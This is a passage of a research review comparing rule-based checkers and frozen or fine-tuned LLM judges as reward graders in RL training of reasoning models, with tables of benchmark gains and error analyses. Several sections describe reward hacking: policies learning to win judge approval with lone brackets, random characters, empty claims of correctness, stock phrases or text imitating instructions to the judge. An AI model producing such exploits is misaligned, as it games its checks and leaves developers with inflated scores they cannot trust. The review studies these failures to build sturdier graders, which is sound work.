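Wan and colleagues use a small judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, arguing that comparing answers is fairly simple and a small model can grade quickly. This is reasonable when the answers are names, dates or short phrases from a document, but less convincing for difficult mathematics. Huang and colleagues tested a model of the same size from the same family, without showing it the question, and it missed 46% of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. About a third of the answers it accepted were wrong.

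Aggarwal and colleagues argue for a large judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on their own problems with three graders and tested it on mathematics and science benchmarks. The average score rose from 13.3 to 31.8 with GPT-OSS-120B, but only to 16.3 with Math-Verify, and it fell to 9.5 with general-verifier. When they trained on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers or short expressions, all three graders led to scores between 28.7 and 30.5. The benefit of a strong judge therefore seems to depend heavily on how hard the answers are to compare.

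GPT-OSS-120B had an unusual advantage in the first of these comparisons because it had also produced the reference answers. It wrote eight solutions to each problem and judged which ones matched, and the researchers kept only the problems where at least five did. A judge may recognise answers in its own style more easily, and may miss mistakes that it also made in the reference. The policy's gains in ability are still real, since the test problems came from other sources.

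The comparison also does not show that the judge needs 120 billion parameters. In the set of 168, Qwen3-4B accepted as many correct answers as o3, but it accepted eight wrong answers, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted two. Nobody trained a policy with Qwen3-4B as the judge in that experiment, so the effect of those extra errors is unknown. GPT-OSS-120B uses only 5.1 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the compute it needs, but all of them have to fit in memory.

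*MM-ReCoder* (2026) compares two sizes of judge. It trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart, and the judge scores the quality of the resulting image. The benchmark gives a low-level score for the chart's details and a high-level score for overall similarity.

| Judge used in training | Low-level score | High-level score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.0 | 82.6 |
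| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.3 | 83.7 |

The small judge provided most of the improvement in overall similarity, but the policy got worse at the details. The researchers suspect that the judge's occasional mistakes misled the policy. The large judge eliminated nearly all of that loss. Judging images is harder than comparing two short answers, so this result doesn't show that a text judge needs 72 billion parameters.

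### What developers use

The table covers five reports in which developers describe how they divide the grading: *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, and reports by Wan and colleagues at Alibaba, Wang and colleagues at Tencent, and Aggarwal and colleagues.

| Model or developer | Rules grade | A model grades | Grading model | Fine-tuned for judging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mathematics with fixed answers, code | Free-form answers, creative writing | Built from DeepSeek-V3 checkpoints | Yes |
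| Qwen3 | Reasoning, instruction following, format | General tasks with a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | No |
| QWENLONG-L1 | Exact matches | The same answers, for equivalence | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | No |
| Tencent | Format of long reasoning | Correctness in mathematics | A 7B model | Not stated |
| Meta | Nothing in the main runs | Equivalence of mathematical objects | GPT-OSS-120B | No |

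DeepSeek trained its grading model on data that included the reasoning behind each reward as well as the reward itself, hoping this would make the model harder to exploit.

Qwen3's developers used rules for the reasoning stage, then added a broader stage with more than 20 kinds of task. For open-ended requests in the second stage, they trained a separate reward model on human preferences. Rules and judges were mostly assigned to different tasks, so both could contribute to the policy's training without grading the same answer, whereas in QWENLONG-L1 both grade the same answer.

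Wang and colleagues also used their 7-billion-parameter judge before reinforcement learning, to select correct solutions for supervised training. Any systematic error in the judge can therefore affect the policy twice, first through the supervised examples and then through the reward.

Assigning graders by task lets developers match the grader to the form of the answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses exact matching for one question-answering dataset, Math-Verify for mathematics and test cases for code. Its frozen judge grades trivia, common-sense, science and medical questions. *Vero* also assigns graders by task, and its policy averaged 57.2 across visual benchmarks, compared with 51.8 when Math-Verify graded everything. The largest gain was in captioning and instruction following, which Math-Verify is poorly suited to grade because it was built to compare mathematical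 expressions.

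## Does adding a frozen judge produce a better model?

In the most direct test, adding a frozen judge produced a better model. Huang and colleagues trained the same policy twice, once with a rule-based check alone and once with a frozen judge as a fallback to the check. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0% with the check alone and 57.3% with the judge added. Most other evidence for hybrid rewards comes from trained verifiers or from experiments in which a judge replaced the rule.

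### The same policy with and without the judge

The policy was the base model Qwen2.5-7B, trained on DeepScaleR questions with GRPO. Each batch had 1,024 questions with eight answers each. In one run, Math-Verify alone set the reward. In the other, the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill judge regraded every answer that Math-Verify had rejected.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rule alone | Rule and frozen judge | Difference |
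|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2 | 92.8 | 93.3 | +0.5 |
| MATH-500 | 64.6 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Minerva Math | 25.7 | 37.5 | 41.2 | +3.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 30.1 | 42.2 | 42.5 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 15.3 | 20.4 | +5.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 36.9 | 62.3 | 64.1 | +1.8 |
| Average | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | +2.3 |

AIME and Minerva Math, a set of university-level science problems, account for nearly two thirds of the gain. The AIME result is more interesting because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the gain is unlikely to come from the policy writing its answers in a different form. If the gain is real, the policy got better at solving the problems. A plausible reason is that the judge rewarded correct answers to hard training questions where the rule had rejected every answer in the group, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

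The judge adds much less than reinforcement learning itself, which raised the average by 14 points with the rule alone. The choice of training questions can also matter more than the judge. When Huang and colleagues switched from DeepScaleR to Skywork-OR1, still using only the rule, the average rose from 55.0% to 58.7%.

### How much of the gain could be chance?

Huang and colleagues report one result per reward, without error bars, and don't mention repeated runs. Each run took about three days on 32 H100 GPUs, so repeats are expensive.

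Some of the noise comes from the benchmarks. On Minerva Math, 3.7 points is 10 of the 272 questions, and on AIME, 5.1 points is about one and a half of the 30 questions. The researchers sampled 32 answers per question for AIME and AMC but only one for the other four benchmarks. By a rough calculation, random variation in the sampled answers gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of about one point, so this variation probably does not explain the whole 2.3-point difference.

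Variation in training is harder to rule out. A separate run with a trained verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, gives some idea of its size. The policy's AIME score fell from 18.6% at step 300 to 16.2% at step 400, then rose to 21.7% at step 550, even though each figure averages 32 answers per question. The AIME gap between the rule-based and hybrid rewards is about as large as the rise from step 400 to step 550. Fixing the random seeds, as *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) does when it adds a judge's preference to a correctness reward, removes some accidental differences between runs, but measuring the rest would require repeated runs.

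The scores in the table also come from the best checkpoint of each run. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, though it should inflate both runs by a similar amount. It can also hide a failure, as in a run with one trained verifier that reached 55.6%, slightly above the rule alone, but later collapsed because the policy had learned to exploit the verifier. Choosing checkpoints on a separate validation set, as Aggarwal and colleagues did, is safer. Huang and colleagues found that the frozen judge's lead persisted as training continued, so it does not depend on one unusually high score.

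The test covers only one policy, from one model family. All six benchmarks were public before Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so its pretraining data may include some of the questions. That would affect both runs and would not by itself favour the judge. But if training works partly by helping the policy recall solutions it has already seen, the gain may not carry over to new problems or to models with different pretraining.

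### What trained verifiers add to the evidence

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on other datasets, but with a trained verifier, general-verifier, as the fallback. On Skywork-OR1, the average rose from 58.7% with the rule to 60.6% with the hybrid. After training on general science questions, the policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, was 41.4% with the rule and 45.0% with the hybrid.

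The paper presents these results as a sign that the hybrid's advantage extends to other data. They support the hybrid design but are weaker evidence about frozen judges. On Skywork-OR1, general-verifier recovers 84% of the rule's false negatives, while the frozen judge recovers only 33%. The general science result may also overstate how well general-verifier works, since the same team made both it and the dataset. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so 3.6 points amounts to seven questions.

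The next table shows how far each hybrid moved the scores compared with the rule alone on the same training questions.

| Benchmark | Frozen judge, DeepScaleR | general-verifier, DeepScaleR | general-verifier, Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| MATH-500 | +2.4 | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| Minerva Math | +3.7 | +5.5 | −3.3 |
| OlympiadBench | +0.3 | −1.3 | +4.0 |
| AIME 2024 | +5.1 | +3.1 | +0.8 |
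| AMC 2023 | +1.8 | +2.9 | +6.6 |
| Average | +2.3 | +2.0 | +1.9 |

All three averages rise by about two points, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance. Results on individual benchmarks are much less consistent. The effects on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench both change sign between columns, so the first column alone doesn't justify concluding that a judge helps most with university-level science. On DeepScaleR, general-verifier also did no better than the frozen judge, although it recovers far more of the rule's false negatives.

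### TinyV

Xu and colleagues built a verifier called TinyV to catch false negatives. They collected 638,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a label. Some came from their audit of Prime Verifier's rejections. For others, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated correct answers in unusual forms, which language models then checked. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a balanced sample of 159,000 examples to output only "True" or "False". A version that reasons before answering led to similar policies but made training almost three times as long.

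With TinyV as the fallback to Prime Verifier, Xu and colleagues trained two policies on their 5,000 hard-to-check Big-Math questions.

| Policy and reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule alone | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rule and TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule alone | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 57.2 |
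| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rule and TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |

The averages rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points, but mostly because of HardVerify-Math. Without it, the gains would be 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. Most of that 1.6 comes from AMC, where the 4.8-point gain amounts to only four questions.

One would expect this pattern if false negatives matter mainly on questions with awkward answers. It also means that a developer who cares about ordinary competition problems would have gained little from TinyV. The training questions were also unusually favourable to TinyV, since all of them were known to cause false negatives and so gave a verifier more correct answers to recover.

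### Could the benchmark's own grader explain the gain?

The choice of grader for a benchmark can favour one training reward over another. Xu and colleagues used Prime Verifier to grade MATH, AMC and Olympiad, but a language model to grade HardVerify-Math, where the large gains appear.

The three rule-graded tests may understate TinyV's benefit. Training with rewards only from Prime Verifier pushes a policy to write answers in forms that Prime Verifier accepts, while training with TinyV does so less. For example, if both policies solved 60% of the problems, but the rule accepted 97% of the Prime Verifier policy's correct answers and 93% of the TinyV policy's, they would score 58.2% and 55.8%, a gap of 2.4 points despite equal ability.

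HardVerify-Math may be biased the other way. TinyV learned from language models' labels, so it may share some of the benchmark grader's tolerances, such as accepting 85.71 for 600/7. A policy that TinyV rewarded for rounding would then also get credit for rounding on the test. But a rule would be a worse grader for HardVerify-Math, because Xu and colleagues selected its questions for causing false negatives. People could settle the matter by grading a sample of both policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote which.

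*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, shows how much a model's score can depend on the grader. It graded 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B first with rules, then with a DeepSeek model as fallback. The rules accepted 739 answers and the fallback another 1,753, so the score was 11% with the rules alone and 37% with the fallback. That difference is ten times larger than the training gains at issue here. *StudyBench* still uses only the rules as a training reward, because they rarely accept a wrong answer, and keeps the language model for ranking models on the leaderboard.

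Huang and colleagues' main result is less exposed to this problem. They adapted their evaluation script from the one used for Qwen2.5-Math, whose checks are rule-based, so the hybrid's extra points did not come from a lenient judge. If the script favours either policy, it probably favours the one trained with the rule. Their general science result is also fairly safe, since a multiple-choice answer can take few forms.

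Wan and colleagues do not isolate the effect of their hybrid reward. Their 32-billion-parameter model improved from 65.6% to 70.7% across seven document question-answering benchmarks, but supervised training before reinforcement learning accounts for 3.1 of those 5.1 points. Their ablations test that supervised stage, a gradual increase in document length and the reuse of hard questions. None changes the reward, so reinforcement learning with exact matching alone could have produced the remaining two points. The benchmark score has the same form as the reward, the maximum of an exact match and a judge's verdict. But the benchmark judge was the much larger DeepSeek-V3, so answers that only the small training judge wrongly accepted would not have raised the score.

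### The judge on its own

A complete test would train one policy with the rule, one with the frozen judge and one with both. Huang and colleagues did not train a policy with only the judge. Aggarwal and colleagues did not combine the two, but they did test a strong frozen judge, GPT-OSS-120B, in place of Math-Verify. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B-Base on each benchmark. PrincipiaBench is their benchmark of problems whose answers are, for example, equations or matrices, and the Principia Collection is their training set of similar problems.

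| Benchmark | Before training | DeepScaleR, rule | DeepScaleR, judge | Principia Collection, rule | Principia Collection, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrincipiaBench | 11.3 | 24.1 | 27.4 | 14.9 | 29.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 20.5 | 43.4 | 45.3 | 29.1 | 45.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 18.1 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 32.3 | 43.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 5.5 | 22.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.2 | 21.8 | 22.3 | 4.0 | 24.0 |

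With DeepScaleR as the training data, the model trained with the judge outscored the one trained with the rule on every benchmark, but by only 1.2 and 0.5 points on the two AIME tests. These small gains are a reason to doubt the size of the 5.1-point AIME gain in Huang and colleagues' experiment, which used the same training questions and a far weaker judge. The two experiments trained different policies, though, so their results could both be right. The judge's largest gain was on PrincipiaBench, where another language model, o3, graded the answers.

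The Principia Collection provides much stronger evidence for using a judge. Training on it with Math-Verify left the policy worse at AIME than it was beforehand, even though AIME answers are easy to check. Math-Verify had misgraded matrices and piecewise functions, which hurt the policy even on questions with whole-number answers. AIME scores roughly doubled instead when the judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which had also generated the reference answers.

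Peng and colleagues' experiment on instruction following tested all three arrangements, and the combination did best overall. But code could check only some of the constraints in the instructions, whereas a rule for checking mathematics can at least be run on every answer.

*G3PO* (2026) makes a three-way comparison in mathematics, but with a process reward model, a network trained to score individual steps of a solution. Simply combining its scores with the verifiable reward under GRPO gave the best result only on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. On harder benchmarks, the verifiable reward alone usually did better. The paper's own method, like HERO, never lets a score overturn the verifier's verdict, and it improved results on every benchmark. These results are little evidence about a fallback judge that answers yes or no, but they show that adding a second grader can make a policy worse.

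A higher average can also hide a loss on one kind of question. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or abstain, and some of the graders were judges. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The policy then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, but the problem was not visible in its overall accuracy or abstention rate. A fallback judge cannot create this kind of blind spot by rejecting answers, but it can leave the rule's own blind spots in place, and a two-point rise in the average would not show which of them remain.

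## Which judge errors only slow training, and which does the model learn to exploit?

Random errors mostly slow training, as long as the judge accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The policy learns to exploit false positives it can reproduce, such as a content-free answer that the judge accepts on many different questions. At the start of training, the policy may write such answers so rarely that an ordinary test of the judge's accuracy contains none of them.

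### How random errors weaken the reward

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a grader's errors with one number, Youden's index:

$$J = \text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} = 1 - \rho^- - \rho^+$$

A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1 and a coin toss has a $J$ of 0. If a grader accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, $J$ is negative.

If the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, $J$ is also the average difference in reward between a correct answer and a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the same group mean from both rewards, which leaves the difference unchanged, and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage of a correct answer is therefore higher than that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma$ on average.

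In Rad and colleagues' simplified model of training, the share $x$ of wrong answers to a question changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,x^2(1-x)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors only change how long this takes. If $J$ is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over.

### When a fallback judge raises J

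As before, let $s$ and $f$ be the rule's recall and false positive rate, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts among those the rule rejected. Then

$$J_{\text{rule}} = s - f, \qquad J_{\text{hybrid}} = s + (1-s)\,a - f - (1-f)\,b$$

The judge raises $J$ only if

$$b\,(1-f) < (1-s)\,a$$

For the earlier worked example, where the rule's recall is 0.88 and the judge recovers half of the missed answers, this gives the 6% limit on wrong answers. The judge has to be stricter when the rule's recall is higher. For the same judge, the limit is about 26% on general science questions, where Math-Verify's recall is 0.47, and only about 3% on DeepScaleR, where the rule's recall is 0.935.

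This condition ignores $\sigma$, which the judge also changes. The judge in the earlier worked example accepts 3.9% of wrong answers and raises $J$ from 0.88 to 0.90. When the policy is right 60% of the time, $J/\sigma$ also rises, from 1.76 to 1.83. When the policy is right 10% of the time, $J/\sigma$ falls from 3.11 to 2.69, because the extra false positives increase the spread of the rewards. These figures apply to large groups. In groups of eight, the judge performs about as well as the rule alone on the hard questions, because it also leaves fewer groups with only zeros. A judge for hard questions should therefore stay well below the limit.

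### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They graded each program with unit tests, flipped some of the verdicts at random, and ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
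| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The policy improved clearly only when $J$ was positive, and it lost nearly all its ability when $J$ was slightly negative. At a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The standard deviation, $\sigma$, may explain part of this. At the starting accuracy, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so GRPO shrinks the signal more with false positives. The theory predicts the reverse late in training, when the policy is nearly always right and most of the judge's remaining errors are false negatives.

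Every noisy run was still behind the clean one when the experiment ended after 1,410 steps, so the experiment does not show that noisy training eventually catches up. A developer with a fixed budget would get a worse model. Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts a permanent gap if training penalises drift from the original model, as DeepSeek's version of GRPO does, because the policy then settles at an accuracy that depends on $J$.

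Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found more tolerance for errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and inverted all the test results for a randomly chosen share of groups. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average late score stayed within one point of the clean run's 0.890. It was two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40% and above. The differences at 30% and below are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, for example, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

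Inverting a whole group is a fairly mild error for GRPO. It reverses every advantage exactly, so if a share $p$ of groups is inverted, the average signal is the clean one multiplied by $1-2p$, which equals $J$. Flipping individual answers scrambles the ranking within each group. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 with inverted groups and 0.864 with individual flips, compared with 0.900 for clean training.

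Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a frozen judge that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score on real tests peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the rewards the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct outputs, but a larger share of the outputs the small judge accepted were wrong. Each result comes from a single run, and each judge graded a different policy's programs, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference. Still, the falling score suggests that the small judge's errors were more than random noise.

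### Errors that the policy can reproduce

A random error does not depend on how the policy writes its answer, so the policy cannot make it more likely. Egashira and colleagues contrast random errors with systematic errors, which depend on some property of the question or answer. When a grader wrongly accepts any answer with a certain feature, the policy can learn to include that feature, which raises the false positive rate during training.

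Gupta and Joshi built such errors into an exact grader for the decimal sums described earlier. One version also accepted any output that contained a particular word. When the word was a polite opener, the policy learned to begin with it but still did most of the arithmetic correctly, with an accuracy of 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the exact grader. When the word was the name of a programming language, the policy learned to write code and invent the code's output, and its accuracy was 0.6%.

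To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a feature $t$:

$$C(t) = \text{mean of } A^*(y) \text{ over all } y \text{ in } S_t$$

where $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the feature and $A^*$ is the advantage each would have under the exact grader. A positive value means that outputs with the feature tend to be better than average. Features that were common at the start and had a positive value led to a plateau, because the policy soon earned full reward whether or not its answer was right. Common features with a negative value led to collapse. Rare features with a negative value usually faded away.

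The grader's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another version, the grader accepted wrong answers close to the true value. When the researchers removed half of the accepted range, leaving only errors in one direction, the grader made fewer mistakes at the start but training went worse. The policy apparently learned to overshoot or undershoot, whichever the grader accepted.

A systematic error can also be too hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies with incomplete but still informative test suites, whose $J$ was positive. The share of false positives did not grow during training. Nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, but the policies did not learn to write such bugs more often. A bug that an incomplete test suite misses is usually specific to one problem, whereas a judge that accepts a lone punctuation mark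 may accept it on thousands of questions.

### How one accepted answer spreads

Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a question it cannot solve. Seven are ordinary mistakes, and the eighth is a single punctuation mark that the rule rejects but the fallback judge accepts. The punctuation mark gets an advantage of +2.65, as would any sole success in a group of eight, so the update makes it more likely and the real attempts less likely.

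If the judge had instead accepted 17 by chance, the policy would have received the same push, but the effect would probably have ended there, because the judge might reject 17 the next time and 17 would rarely match the reference on another question. The punctuation mark, however, can earn reward again, and the total push towards it grows as it becomes more common. The total is 2.65 when one of the eight answers is the punctuation mark, about 3.5 when two are (+1.73 each), and 4 when four are (+1 each). Once all eight answers are punctuation marks and the judge accepts them all, every advantage is zero, so nothing in the reward pushes the policy back towards real answers.

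On a question that the policy can often solve, correct answers earn the same reward and compete with the punctuation mark. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) starts from a known result for training that penalises drift from a reference model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same reward get the same factor, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If the reference model writes the correct answer 1,000 times as often as the punctuation mark, the trained policy should too. If the reference model almost never solves the question, the punctuation mark may be more likely than the correct answer from the start and come to make up most of the trained policy's answers.

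The formula treats each question separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. To study this, *Wrong the Same Way* varied how many questions shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the false positive rate fixed. It reports that sharing can suppress hacking as well as amplify it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when wrong answers make up a growing share $q$ of the accepted ones. Let $g$, $h$ and $n$ be the directions in which the policy's weights would have to move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers more likely. In a simplified version of training, $q$ grows when

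$$(h-g)\cdot(g-n) + q\,\lVert h-g\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to write correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours the wrongly accepted ones. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$ if the directions stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself.

The policy can't learn to exploit a judge error until it has written the flawed answer at least once. Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of 174,760 outputs from an untrained policy, or about one in 9,200, matched any of 14 families of hacking patterns. But each training step in Huang and colleagues' experiments produced 8,192 answers. At that rate, a run would produce about one such output per step, and several hundred by step 450.

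### A fine-tuned judge and its frozen original

Huang and colleagues saw this kind of hacking when they trained the same policy as before with their fine-tuned version of the small R1-Distill judge as the fallback. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the frozen original on answers that the rules reject.

For about 450 steps, the rewards agreed closely with GPT-4o's grades. Then the rewards surged while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, and the policy's benchmark scores collapsed. Most outputs that fooled the judge were a single symbol or a long string of meaningless characters. In its written reasoning for one case, the judge treated a lone bracket as a set containing the reference answer and concluded that the two were equivalent.

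The same thing happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on general science questions. On Skywork-OR1, even the best checkpoint averaged 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rule alone. After training on general science, the policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its score before training.

When the frozen original was the fallback on DeepScaleR, the rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's grades and the policy reached the 57.3% average reported earlier. A developer who chose a judge by accuracy alone would have picked the fine-tuned one and ended up with a worse policy.

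### How often frozen judges accept content-free answers

The frozen judge was clearly vulnerable to deceptive outputs. Huang and colleagues paired 471 DeepScaleR questions with 13 kinds of deceptive output, including single symbols, random characters, unsupported claims of correctness and text that imitated instructions to the judge. The table shows the average percentage of these outputs that each frozen judge accepted.

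| Parameters | Qwen2.5, general | Qwen2.5-Math | R1-Distill, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.2 | 23.7 | 12.3 |
| 7B | 3.7 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| 14B | 2.2 | not tested | 1.6 |
| 32B | 2.6 | not tested | 1.8 |
| 72B | 1.2 | 12.0 | not tested |

Larger judges usually accepted fewer of these outputs, but mathematical models accepted far more than general models of the same size. Even the 72-billion-parameter mathematical model accepted about twice as many as the 1.5-billion-parameter general model. A mathematical model therefore seems a poor choice of judge, especially since mathematical training barely improved accuracy on real answers.

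Average acceptance rates can hide a serious weakness, because a policy can exploit a judge with a single pattern that works. The general 32-billion-parameter model accepted 2.6% of outputs overall, but 16.6% of those that contained a claim to be correct and an empty explanation. The small mathematical model accepted 77.9% of outputs with this pattern.

The rates also vary between tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of outputs that consisted only of symbols or stock opening phrases, even though the model had the lowest average in the table. Different patterns and prompts probably explain much of the gap, so a low rate in one setup is weak evidence of a low rate in another.

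Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy did not exploit the frozen judge because the policy was too weak to find the judge's flaws. This is plausible, but it does not explain the difference between the two runs very well, since both started from the same policy. The frozen judge accepted 23.6% of lone symbols, not far below the fine-tuned judge's 29.5%, and it accepted more random text, 20.8% against 10.6%. A policy that could find these flaws in one judge could presumably have found them in the other.

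The prompts may have mattered. The frozen judge saw only the two answers and was explicitly told to reject nonsense, while the fine-tuned judge also saw the question but had no such instruction. A single symbol that the judge accepts almost every time would also be easier to exploit than several that it accepts occasionally, and an average acceptance rate cannot distinguish the two cases.

The result could also be due to chance. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs with the same policy and judge but different random seeds. Five collapsed, mostly to empty outputs. If the frozen judge had the same weakness, a single run would have had an even chance of showing no problem.

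### Is a frozen judge safer?

Other experiments show that policies do exploit frozen judges. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the only reward on grade-school mathematics. The judge received the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Its scores rose sharply, while the policy's accuracy on test questions peaked early. The policy had learned to add excessive brackets and made-up web-page tags. Gupta and Joshi also report a run in which a general-purpose judge was the only reward and 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase.

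In both cases the judge was the only source of reward, whereas Huang and colleagues used it only when the rule rejected an answer. The rule may help indirectly by guaranteeing reward for most correct answers, which then compete with the exploit. But it cannot block the exploit, because every content-free answer it rejects then goes to the judge.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a judge did no measurable harm. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions by citing the facts that determined them. A program could score each explanation exactly, so they could replace the exact reward with flawed ones and measure the damage.

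One flawed reward checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones, so the policy learned to cite almost everything. In one run, the flawed reward reached 0.940 on held-out cases while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When a Claude Haiku model identified which facts each explanation cited, the policy's true score reached 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact reward. This was a single run, and recognising cited facts is a different task from deciding whether two answers are equivalent.

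Arunkumar and colleagues measured the judge's errors on prepared examples. It was slightly too strict on average and scored the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time. Across their experiments, rewards that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that underrated them, for the same amount of ranking error. A second implementation also found that overrating did more damage, but the ratio was not exactly the same. A fallback judge can be strict because the rule has already accepted most correct answers. If the judge rejects a doubtful case, the policy is no worse off than with the rule alone.

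Huang and colleagues kept both judges' weights fixed while the policy trained. Their comparison therefore suggests that fine-tuning can make a judge easier to exploit, but it does not show whether updating the judge during training would help. Fine-tuning also does not always lead to hacking. General-verifier is fine-tuned too and accepted 18.1% of random text, yet they saw no hacking when they trained with it.

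The best argument for keeping the judge's weights fixed is that its errors don't change during training. A developer can measure them beforehand, and a test that finds a flaw still applies at the end. The drawback is that an exploit keeps earning reward once the policy finds it. Updating the judge, as *Cooper* does, could fix the flaw being exploited, but could also introduce new ones that no earlier test would have covered.

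Based on current evidence, a frozen general-purpose judge is a safer starting point than a judge fine-tuned only for accuracy. The evidence comes from only a few runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy, and a stronger policy might find flaws that this one missed.

### Judges that output only a verdict

The two xVerify models, which return a verdict without writing any reasoning, were the most robust judges in Huang and colleagues' tests, accepting only 0.1% and 0.4% of the deceptive outputs. When the larger one served as the fallback during training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy's AIME score peaked in the final steps.

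Huang and colleagues offer two reasons. A judge that reasons in words can be misled by the answer it is reading and then generate a justification for accepting it, as with the lone bracket. A model trained only to separate correct from incorrect answers may learn to ignore irrelevant text.

The second reason is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the judge frozen. The xVerify models are trained verifiers, so the experiment does not show whether a general-purpose model would become equally robust if prompted to answer only yes or no. That prompt would also remove the step-by-step reasoning that helps with difficult equivalences. The training result comes from one run, but it is still the best evidence for any ready-made judge in this setting.

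### Training on examples to reject

Huang and colleagues built their fine-tuning data from a strong model's attempts at real questions, so it probably contained very few single symbols or strings of random characters. An obvious fix is to add such outputs, labelled as wrong.

One study trained a judge on truncated responses labelled as incorrect. The judge then accepted only 0.1% of the symbols and stock phrases that other judges had wrongly accepted. The study did not test whether this protection held when a policy trained against the judge.

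Another study fine-tuned a judge on exploits discovered in advance before using it for training. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. But a later search found new exploits that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Fine-tuning also turns the frozen judge into a trained verifier, so the developer has to check its accuracy again.

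A simple program can stop the crudest exploits without changing the judge. If the reference answer is a number, the program can reject any answer without a digit or a number word before it reaches the judge. This filter would catch a lone symbol, but not random text that contains digits.

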